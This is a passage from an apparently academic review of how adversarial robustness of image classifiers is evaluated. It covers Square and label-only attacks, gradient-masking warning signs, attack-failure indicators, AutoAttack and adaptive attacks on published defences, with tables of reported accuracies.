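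In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) use the network's gradients to choose the altered scores. For each query, their program looks for probabilities whose margin would change in a very different direction from the true margin. It keeps the predicted class the same and changes the probabilities by at most 0.5 in total.

They prove that, for very small steps, a random search wrongly keeps or discards a change with probability at least θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the true gradient and the gradient of the reported margin. For an angle of 50°, the bound is 28%. The bound weakens as the steps grow, and Square moves pixel values across the whole permitted range in one step, so the theorem may guarantee nothing against it. In practice, the defence reduced Square's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 99.4%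 to 30.7%, with at most 1,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.05.

The evidence that this defence withstands adaptive attacks is weak. On an ImageNet transformer, Javeri and colleagues tried Pendulum and an attack that averages ten answers to each query, and the better of the two succeeded on 30.1% of pictures. They don't state the norm. If it was ℓ∞, the adaptive attacks did worse than ordinary Square, which succeeded on 33.8%. Averaging doesn't help here anyway, because the defence isn't random, so the attacker gets the same answer ten times and can take only a tenth as many steps. Pendulum may also have needed more than 1,000 queries, as it did against AAA-sine.

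### Too few queries

Square can also fail on an unaltered network that gives the same scores every time. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy after 100 and 2,500 queries:

| Network | Training | No attack | 100 queries | 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28, 8/255 | Ordinary | 94.78% | 39.38% | 0.09% |
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28, 8/255 | Adversarial | 87.02% | 78.30% | 67.44% |
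| ImageNet WideResNet-50, 4/255 | Ordinary | 77.11% | 52.27% | 9.25% |
| ImageNet WideResNet-50, 4/255 | Adversarial | 66.30% | 59.20% | 51.11% |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network has almost no robustness, but it looks moderately robust if the attack stops after 100 queries instead of 2,500. Over the same range, the adversarially trained network loses another 11 points of accuracy, and nothing in the table suggests that the decline has stopped.

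The query limit also changes the search. Andriushchenko and colleagues rescale the schedule for shrinking the squares to fit the number of iterations. With 1,000 iterations instead of 10,000, the squares already shrink at the first iteration, so the attack hardly uses the largest ones.

Square has much more to search on large images. With the usual setting, it can place and colour its first square in 245,000 ways on a 224-by-224 image, but only 5,408 on a 32-by-32 one. The squares also stop shrinking at 3 by 3 pixels after 10,000 iterations, so the attack never adjusts single pixels, which it does on CIFAR-10.

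Square quickly fooled a network as large as an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 at a budget of 0.05, but it is less reliable at 4/255, about a third of that budget. Boytsov and colleagues attacked four ordinary ImageNet networks at the smaller budget, using 200 pictures. PGD reduced all four to zero accuracy, but Square left ResNet-18 with 2%, ResNet-50 with 7%, ResNet-152 with 12% and a vision transformer with 18%. A network with no robustness and usable gradients can therefore still score well above zero under Square.

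Running the attack for longer can also give a misleading result. When Dashtbani and colleagues raised the limit from 1,000 queries to 10,000, Square's success against their widest random scaling rose only from 44.5% to 46.2%. They take such small increases as a sign of genuine robustness. In the same experiment, however, Square's success against AAA-sine rose only from 44.0% to 46.2%, and Pendulum then fooled that defence on 81% of pictures, so Square's search had got stuck while there were still adversarial examples to find.

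Restarts can help a search that gets stuck by bad luck. If one run has a 20% chance of fooling the network on a particular picture, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent runs will fool it. Restarts help much less if every run gets stuck for the same reason.

On adversarially trained networks, good white-box attacks usually find errors that Square misses, so Square gives a looser upper bound on robust accuracy. On the adversarially trained networks of Ma and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues, PGD on logit differences left accuracy about 9 and 6 points lower, respectively, than Square did. The gap was larger on the single network that Boytsov and colleagues built on a classifier trained at 8/255, where accuracy was 60.8% after Square and 43.6% after the transfer attack.

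### What could affect a background-suppressing network

Top-GAP, ISNet and the gradient-penalised networks give the same scores each time they receive the same picture. Stochastic ISNet draws classes at random, but only during training. Randomness could still enter by accident if a network is left in training mode. Boytsov and colleagues point out that its dropout layers then stay active, switching off a random set of units at every query. An evaluator can rule this out by sending the same picture twice and comparing the scores.

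None of these methods alters the scores after the network computes them. Top-GAP's ℓ1 term may shrink the logits, but that alone doesn't disrupt the Square attack, because Square compares margins, and dividing every margin by ten doesn't change which of two is smaller.

The limits of random search still apply, and Top-GAP's top-k mean could make them worse. Suppose k = 1, the highest value in the "dog" map of a cat picture is 3.0, and a background position has the value 1.0. Suppose also that three particular squares would each add 0.8 to that background value. Together they would bring it to 3.4 and raise the "dog" logit, but one alone brings it only to 1.8, so the logit stays at 3.0. Unless that square lowers the margin in some other way, Square discards it, and the next attempt starts from 1.0 again.

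PGD also gets no gradient from that position, so the two attacks can miss the same adversarial example for the same reason. The ℓ1 term makes this more likely by keeping unselected values low. The effect should be weaker in the real networks, where k is larger and one square usually changes many positions. Still, Square isn't a fully independent check on Top-GAP.

The closest measured precedent is Boytsov and colleagues' single network with a classifier trained at 2/255. The network is deterministic, its scores are unaltered, and gradients pass through all its layers. Its accuracy was 41.0% under the Square attack and 15.2% under the transfer attack. Its training used adversarial examples, which Top-GAP's doesn't, so the size of the gap may be different for Top-GAP.

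### Attacks that use only the predicted label

Some attacks use only the predicted class and ignore the scores. HopSkipJump, by Jianbo Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, starts from a picture that the network already gets wrong and moves it towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary, where the answer changes. It makes many small random changes there, uses the resulting labels to estimate which way the boundary faces, takes a step, and moves back towards the original. RayS, by Jinghui Chen and Gu, searches for a direction instead of estimating one. It assigns a plus or minus sign to every pixel value, measures how far it must move in that direction to change the answer, and flips blocks of signs to shorten the distance.

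Label-only attacks avoid the problem of altered scores. AAA and gradient confusion don't change the predicted class, so they make these attacks essentially no harder. Fu and colleagues say the same of their own defence, and Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that random scaling doesn't protect against such attacks. A random ensemble is different, because its labels can also change from query to query.

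Label-only attacks could also help when the scores near the original picture are uninformative. HopSkipJump works at the decision boundary, so a flat region around the original doesn't necessarily stop it. In the top-k example, it could start from a picture where the background position already has a high value, whereas Square has to build up that value from the original.

The price is a much slower search. Chen and colleagues compared Square with RamBo, another label-only attack, on the ordinary CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28. Each attack had 2,500 queries per picture:

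| ℓ2 budget | Accuracy under RamBo | Accuracy under Square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.78% | 18.75% |
| 1.5 | 94.10% | 0.31% |
| 2.0 | 69.50% | 0.02% |
| 2.5 | 10.38% | 0.01% |

At a budget of 1.5, RamBo hardly lowers the accuracy of a network that Square breaks almost completely. So a label-only attack's failure after a few thousand queries is very weak evidence of robustness. If the attack succeeds on images that PGD and Square failed to break, those successes are real and lower the upper bound on robust accuracy.

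In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) ran nine attacks, including AutoAttack and RayS, and counted a picture as robust only if it survived all of them. On six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks without their defence, accuracy was less than 0.1 points lower under the nine attacks than under AutoAttack alone, so RayS added almost nothing where gradient attacks already worked well. With the defence, which switches off units that matter little to the predicted class, the nine attacks lowered accuracy by up to about three points more than AutoAttack did. Kulkarni and Weng don't report how much of that extra drop came from RayS, and six of the nine were transfer attacks aimed at the defence's known weakness.

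## Other tests for masked gradients

The Square attack can also miss adversarial examples, so evaluators look for signs that a gradient attack is failing as well. They can check whether the attack does better with a larger budget, whether it stopped too early, and whether it finds an adversarial example they have planted.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

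- A one-step attack fools more pictures than an iterative one. PGD can start with the same step as FGSM and then improve on it, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. The white-box attacker has all the same information and more. Evaluators use the Square attack to look for this sign.
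- An attack with no budget fails on some pictures. If every pixel can take any value, the attacker can turn a cat into a dog or a plain grey square, so adversarial examples certainly exist.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 random points or more. If wrong answers filled one part in 20,000 of the permitted range, that many points would hit at least one of them with a probability above 99%. A gradient attack that misses such a large target is working badly.
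- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful. Every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, and doubling the budget normally lowers it a great deal.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the results to expect when gradients aren't masked. It tested eight adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. One of these, trained with TRADES at 8/255, kept 49.63% accuracy under a strong gradient attack at 8/255 and 19.27% at 16/255. Under the Square attack, which doesn't use gradients, it kept 27.82% at 16/255. On all eight networks, accuracy was 5.5 to 10.7 points higher under Square than under the gradient attack.

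The test without a budget is especially useful because the evaluator knows the correct result in advance. A working attack should fool the network on every picture, so any other result means the attack has failed.

Any one of the five signs is a good reason to distrust an evaluation. But Athalye and colleagues caution that the signs may not cover every case of masking, so the absence of all five doesn't show that the gradients are useful.

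### A masked defence that passed the checklist

Many researchers have nevertheless treated the list as a test that a defence can pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that do so and gives a counterexample.

Their example is Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or activations every time it runs. Training adjusts the amount of noise and also uses adversarial examples. Popovic and colleagues compared such networks with adversarially trained networks without noise. They ran PGD with ten steps and five restarts, first with an ordinary gradient at each step and then with the average of several gradients, each computed with fresh noise. These are the ImageNet accuracies for one version of the method:

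| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

The noisy networks seem more robust than the plain ones until the attacker averages out the noise, and then they are less robust. This happened in all 16 combinations of network, budget and type of noise. Masking explains the apparent gain from the noise, but the noisy networks still have considerable robustness from their adversarial training.

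Popovic and colleagues rely on the original paper for the claim that the method passes the checklist, and report no checklist results for their own networks. They recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but warn that even the longer version may miss some gradient masking.

### Measuring how far the gradient misleads

A checklist gives yes-or-no answers, but Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, looked for ways to measure how severe the masking is. He began by plotting the loss along the gradient direction, starting from a test picture. In an ordinary network, the loss rises quickly and stays high. In a robust network, it rises much more slowly. In a network with masked gradients, it rises sharply close to the picture and then falls, so a full-size step in that direction overshoots the peak.

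Gomes then tested five measures on 25 CIFAR-10 networks:

- The average size of the gradient.
- The cosine similarity between the changes that FGSM and ten-step PGD make to the same picture. A value near 1 means that the first gradient already points towards the place where PGD ends up.
- The average cosine similarity between PGD's total change after one step and its total change after the next. A low value means that PGD keeps having to correct its course.
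- The linearisation error, which is the gap between a logit's real value after a change to the picture and the value that the gradient predicts, divided by the real value.
- The similarity between the gradient at the picture and the gradient at a nearby point on the decision boundary.

The two measures based on PGD's path worked best, and the one based on the decision boundary worked worst. The table shows the similarity between FGSM and PGD for six of the networks, along with their accuracy under attack at 8/255. SPSA is the attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs:

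| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 |
| Adversarial, PGD at 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| Adversarial, FGSM at 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% | 0.48 |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 0.12 |
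| Gradient penalty on all logits | 63.5% | 18.5% | 13.0% | 22.0% | 10.0% | 0.67 |

The network trained with FGSM is more accurate under FGSM than without any attack, and its accuracy rises further, to 88.5%, when the budget doubles. Its gradients are useless to an attack that takes a single large step, but PGD, which takes smaller steps, breaks it completely. Masking is harder to detect in Feature Scatter, a published variant of adversarial training. Its accuracy under PGD fell only from 67.5% to 61.5% when the budget doubled. Such a small drop is a warning sign of masked gradients, and AutoAttack lowered the accuracy to 39.0% at 8/255.

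Gradient clipping, which limits the size of the weight updates during training, produced a network that would pass most of the checklist, although Gomes reports no test with random sampling. PGD lowered the network's accuracy more than FGSM or SPSA did, lowered it further with a larger budget, and reduced it to 0% with no limit on the budget. Yet PGD still overestimated the network's robustness by 11.5 points. This example is more relevant to background suppression than the noisy networks are, because Top-GAP and ISNet, like the clipped network, have no randomness at test time.

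Of the six networks, the one with the gradient penalty is the closest to background-suppressing training, although its penalty covers the whole picture. It shows no sign of serious masking, so its modest robustness seems real. PGD is stronger than FGSM and SPSA, AutoAttack lowers accuracy by only three more points, and the similarity is close to that of the adversarially trained network. These accuracies are rough, since they appear to come from 200 pictures or fewer.

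The similarity scores would be of limited use on Top-GAP because the ordinary network scores 0.06, as low as the worst masked network, even though PGD breaks it easily. A low score therefore shows that the loss curves sharply, but not that PGD fails. Gomes recommends comparing each network with a robust network of the same architecture. A method that uses no adversarial training would also need to be compared with an ordinary network.

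### Debugging the attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, treat a failed attack as a programmer would treat faulty software. They define six automatic checks, each linked to a fix:

1. *Unavailable gradients.* The gradient is exactly zero, or computing it causes an error. The fix is to replace the troublesome operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.
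2. *Unstable predictions.* The program draws 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 from the picture and measures the loss at each. If the loss differs from its original value by an average of 10% or more, the attacker should average gradients over many nearby points.
3. *Silent success.* The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that the network classifies correctly. The fix is to keep the best point found.
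4. *Incomplete optimisation.* The program records the best loss so far at every step. If the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement, the attack needs more steps or larger ones.
5. *Transfer failure.* The adversarial example fools the substitute network used to compute gradients, but not the real one. The attacker needs a better substitute.
6. *Unconstrained attack failure.* The attack fails even without a budget. The attacker should try a different loss.

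Pintor and colleagues found the silent success bug in the PGD implementations of the four most widely used attack libraries, including Foolbox.

They repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 pictures each and then applied the fixes. The table shows four of these defences and an adversarially trained network:

| Network | Original attack | Problems found | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
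| Defensive distillation | 95% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 9% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | Transfer failure | 1% |
| Adversarial training | 48% | None | – |

The ensemble's inventors had used ten steps of PGD, and the only fix needed was to increase this to 100, which lowered accuracy from 48% to zero. The check for incomplete optimisation would probably also have flagged Top-GAP's 20-step result, since 30 more steps lowered accuracy by 20 points. The check needs only the loss values that PGD has already computed.

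A failed unconstrained attack is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran AutoAttack's two versions of PGD on six published robust networks, with no limit on how much they could change each picture. On every network, the attacks failed on at least two of the ten pictures tested, and Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. However, one of the six networks uses a defence by Carmon and colleagues, which trains on extra unlabelled pictures, and Gomes reduced the same defence to 0% accuracy with ordinary PGD and no limit. The attacks may therefore have failed because of how AutoAttack's PGD behaves without a limit, and their failure doesn't show that the accuracy measured at 8/255 is far too high.

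A stronger attack could still succeed even if none of the six checks detects a problem. Pintor and colleagues compare the checks to software testing, which can rule out known bugs but can't prove that there are no others.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack on a problem with a known answer. They modify the network so that every picture has an adversarial example within the budget, and then check whether the attack finds one. For each test picture, the procedure is:

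1. Draw random points well inside the budget and others exactly at its limit. With a budget of 8/255, for example, the inner points could lie within 4/255 of the picture and the outer points at 8/255.
2. Run all the points through the original network, except for its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the original picture and the inner points, and one for the outer points. Skip the picture if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
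4. Rescale the new layer's weights so that its logits cover the same range as the original network's.
5. Attack the new classifier with the method used in the original evaluation.

Every outer point is an adversarial example for the new classifier, since it lies within the budget and has a different class from the original picture. The new classifier also keeps nearly all of the original network, including most features that could mask its gradients. If the attack can't find an adversarial example for the new classifier, its failure on the original network is poor evidence of robustness.

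To check that the test isn't too easy, Zimmermann and colleagues also try about as many random points as the attack has steps. Adding more inner points, or moving the decision boundary closer to the outer ones, makes the test harder. They recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds on nearly every picture. The attack fails the test if it never reaches that success rate, or if random guessing succeeds just as often.

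They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences that stronger attacks have since broken or badly weakened. With a pass mark of 95%, the attacks in 11 of these evaluations failed the test. One of the two evaluations that wrongly passed had a bug outside the attack itself. The attack was set to move pictures away from the network's answer rather than the correct answer, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test was too easy for the other evaluation, because random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

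The most striking failure was the evaluation of *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021), a teacher-guided training method by Sarkar and colleagues. The original attack found the planted adversarial examples for only 4% of pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the network's batch normalisation layers were still in training mode, so the network changed during the attack. They froze these layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The new attack passed the test on every picture and lowered the defence's accuracy from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

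The test can also compare attacks. A classifier with a defence by Mustafa and colleagues had 32.32% accuracy under the original PGD, 8.16% under AutoAttack's PGD, and 0.71% under FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes an error. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder, the two versions of PGD found fewer of the planted examples, while FAB still found all of them.

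Top-GAP has no ordinary last layer, so it would need a modified version of the test. Zimmermann and colleagues advise keeping the original type of mechanism in such cases. An evaluator could therefore train two new class maps and keep the top-k mean, so that the attack still has to compute gradients through the top-k selection. This would show directly whether PGD with 20 or 50 steps can find adversarial examples in such a network.

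### AutoAttack

Most of these tests require some judgement from the evaluator. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, took another approach with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as robust only if all four fail:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps.
- APGD on a loss based on differences between logits, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
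- FAB, also aimed at nine classes.
- The Square attack, with 5,000 queries.

APGD starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at fixed checkpoints, the first after 22 of the 100 steps. It halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size.

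The second loss is the *difference of logits ratio*, or DLR. In its basic form, it is:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Suppose the true class has a logit of 9 and the next two classes have logits of 6 and 1. The DLR loss is then −3/8. If training makes every logit 100 times larger, the DLR loss is still −3/8, but the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. A CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues kept 79.67% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 41.16% with a targeted version of DLR.

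Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without randomness. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. These results for four CIFAR-10 networks, two of them from defences by Pang and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues, show why it needs several attacks:

| Network | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
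|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan and colleagues | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |

Square makes the largest difference on the k-winners-take-all network, where FAB fails on every picture. Square was also the strongest of the four attacks on most of the MNIST networks. But on Chan and colleagues' network, using Square alone would have overestimated robust accuracy by about 71 points.

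Croce and Hein's results also give a rough estimate of how often the Square attack would have exposed a bad evaluation. They tested 25 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, and AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nine to more than ten points below the published figure. Square alone gave a lower accuracy than the published figure for only four of those nine, in one case by just 0.13 points, and for none of the other 16. In this sample, a Square accuracy below the published figure was a reliable sign of a serious overestimate, but this check missed most of the serious overestimates.

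In September 2021, according to project notes reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, AutoAttack's developers added automatic warnings for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. Pintor and colleagues report that the warnings cover problems such as randomness and zero gradients, and that RobustBench also marks an evaluation as potentially flawed if Square reduces accuracy more than the three gradient-based attacks do. They add that this check can miss flawed evaluations because black-box attacks such as Square are slow and may also fail.

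AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness without obvious warning. In a loss that subtracts one logit from another, one logit may have a much larger gradient and push the attack in a poor direction. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that an attack designed by Guo and colleagues for this problem was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. AUTO-ART is a testing program with a quick check for masking, and Talluri reports that 92% of its alarms were correct. That figure does not measure how many masked networks the check missed.

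AutoAttack is still the most useful common test, and it produced the 75.28% that Bunzel reports for the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench.

### A diagnosis from voting machines

Masked gradients can also appear in networks that nobody designed to be robust. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. They used only ordinary training, on one set of pictures with clearly filled or empty bubbles and on a larger set that also included borderline marks. They then ran APGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles, first with the cross-entropy loss and then with the difference between the two logits. These are the accuracies that remained:

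| Network and training pictures | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks only | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
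| VGG-16, with borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, with borderline marks | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

The cross-entropy results show two of the warning signs. At a budget of 255/255, an attacker can replace a filled bubble with an empty one, so no classifier can be robust. All three networks still keep between 45% and 100% accuracy. Accuracy also rises with the budget, from 16.8% to 64.7% for the first network.

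To find the cause, Mahmood and colleagues checked the gradient at each step of a 20-step PGD attack. For the ResNet-20 trained on clear marks, the first gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 pictures. They then worked through the last layer by hand for a borderline mark that gave a ResNet-20 a zero gradient. The logits were 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank", so the probability of "blank" was about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. This is below the normal range of 32-bit numbers, so the program rounded it to zero and the gradient vanished, as it did in Ma and colleagues' overconfident network.

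A very similar mark had logits of 18.5 and −18.1. Its probability of "blank" was about 10⁻¹⁶, not zero, and its gradient was not zero either. Random starting points don't reliably fix a zero gradient, because it can still be zero after the first step.

The new loss worked because it uses the difference between the logits, which doesn't depend on the rounded probabilities. Mahmood and colleagues had to leave out DLR's denominator because it needs a third class. With the new loss, APGD reduced every network to 0% accuracy at a budget of 255/255, and accuracy no longer rose with the budget.

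The two ResNet-20s show that we can't use a warning sign of masked gradients to predict the size of the error in robust accuracy at a smaller perturbation budget. At 8/255, the cross-entropy attack overestimated robust accuracy by at least 30 points for the network trained with borderline marks. For the network trained on clear marks, robust accuracy stayed at 100% under attacks with either loss, even though its cross-entropy gradients were just as useless.

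Top-GAP's ℓ1 term makes this failure less likely by discouraging such large logits. Where it does occur, a gradient-free attack can fail for the same reason if the evaluator gives it the rounded probabilities instead of the logits. The probabilities stay at exactly 1 and 0 after each small change, so they don't show which changes help the attack.

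## Attacks built for one defence, and proven bounds

Mahmood and colleagues broke their ballot classifiers by finding out why the gradient was zero and choosing a loss that avoided the problem. This is an *adaptive attack*, one designed for a specific defence with full knowledge of how it works. Adaptive attacks can give a much lower upper bound on robust accuracy than a standard set of attacks does. No attack can provide a lower bound, which requires a mathematical proof.

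### Three repairs for a bad gradient

Athalye and colleagues developed a repair for each of their three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

*Backward pass differentiable approximation*, or BPDA, is an attack for shattered gradients. A program computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the picture through the layers to get the loss, and the backward pass works back from the loss to the pixels using each layer's derivative. If a layer f has no useful derivative, the attacker finds a smooth function g with g(x) ≈ f(x), keeps f in the forward pass, and uses the derivative of g in the backward pass.

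In the one-pixel example, the staircase h(x) stays close to x, so the attacker can use g(x) = x, which has a slope of 1 everywhere. FGSM now has a direction to follow and raises the pixel from 0.495 to 0.526, where the loss with the real staircase is +0.015 and the classifier is wrong.

Replacing the layer on both passes was much less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend. BPDA often needs extra steps because each gradient is slightly wrong. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA can also give a more useful gradient for a network that is already differentiable, as Top-GAP is.

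For stochastic gradients, the attacker averages over the randomness, a technique called *expectation over transformation*. If a defence makes a random choice r on each run, the attacker tries to raise the average loss, whose gradient is the average of the individual gradients:

∇ₓ E[L(x, r)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(x, rᵢ)

Averaging the gradient over copies of the picture with random noise added can also help an attack on a network that has no randomness, as it did with k-winners-take-all. In the earlier ripple example, the slope is 1 + 4·cos(1000x), so the slope at a single point often has the wrong sign. The average slope at 100 random points across the budget is about 1, with a typical error of 0.3, so its sign is almost always right.

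When gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can use *reparameterisation*. Suppose a defence runs a long computation g that moves each picture to a nearby "natural" one before classifying it. The attacker writes the picture as x = h(z), where h produces only pictures that g leaves unchanged. The attacker then searches over z without needing the gradient of g.

### Nine defences from one conference

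Athalye and colleagues tested all nine defences accepted at the 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. The budgets and datasets differ, so the rows can't be ranked against each other:

| Defence | How it works | Main repair | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns pixel values into steps | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | BPDA, averaging | 0% |
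| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects adversarial examples by their distance from neighbours | None needed | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units | Averaging | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position | Averaging | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards a more probable one | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with a similar one from a generator | BPDA | 55% |
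| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | – | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds examples made on an earlier network | – | 15% |

Only the last two did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks could not lower their accuracy below the level claimed for them. Defense-GAN was the only defence that was just partly broken. Reparameterisation would defeat an ideal version of it, because the attacker can search among the generator's own pictures, which a perfect defence would pass on unchanged. The real defence reproduces those pictures imperfectly, which disrupts the attack, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead and succeeded 45% of the time.

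An attack that averages over many random choices lowered the accuracy of the random resizing defence from 32.8% to zero. The paper that introduced the defence had dismissed such an attack as computationally impossible.

Adversarial training can also suffer when the attack used in training is too weak, as it was for k-winners-take-all and thermometer encoding. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a published accuracy of 80%, which fell to 30% under BPDA, well below what adversarial training achieves alone.

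### Thirteen defences with adaptive evaluations

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also designed adaptive attacks to test it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences, and nearly all of these defences had been tested this way. Better attacks, built from already well-known techniques, lowered the accuracy of all thirteen.

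One of the thirteen was an ensemble of detectors, one for each class, trained on adversarial examples. The inventors' attack only tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, which can rise without changing the answer. If the true class scores 5 and a wrong class scores 3, adding 2 to both raises the wrong class's score but leaves the true class ahead. An attack on the difference between a chosen wrong class's score and the highest score lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%.

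Another defence, ME-Net, erases random pixels and reconstructs the picture. Its inventors' attack reduced accuracy to 35%, and averaging over 40 random erasures reduced it to 15%. Further attacks on the classifier alone, without the erasing step, could not get accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged pictures seems to have produced a little real robustness without any adversarial examples, so background suppression could plausibly have a similarly small effect.

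No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences. The study adds an informal "no free lunch" rule that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but still isn't robust. For example, AutoAttack's inventors had tested it on four of the same defences, and it only partly succeeded against two that tailored attacks broke completely. The study concludes that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, and recommends keeping them simple because every extra component can introduce a mistake.

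### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A more recent case is especially relevant to Top-GAP because it also involves sorting scores. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported, without adversarial training, about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255. The CIFAR-100 result was about five percentage points above the best dedicated method.

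The defence gives the network several copies of each picture at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. It also adds a small classifier to many of the intermediate layers, because an attack that fools the final layer often fails to fool earlier ones. A rule called CrossMax combines their logits:

1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all its logits.
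2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, output the k-th highest value across the layers. The released code uses k = 3.

The rule prevents one overconfident layer from deciding the answer, but it also removes information an attacker could use. Suppose four layers give "dog" the values 0, −2, −4 and −5, and the output is −4. An attack that raises the last value from −5 to −4.1 has made progress, but the output is still −4 and its gradient with respect to that value is zero.

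Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the released code and attacked 100 pictures from each dataset. In the next table, each version of PGD adds to the one above it:

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
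| Made on a copy that takes the mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a similar APGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

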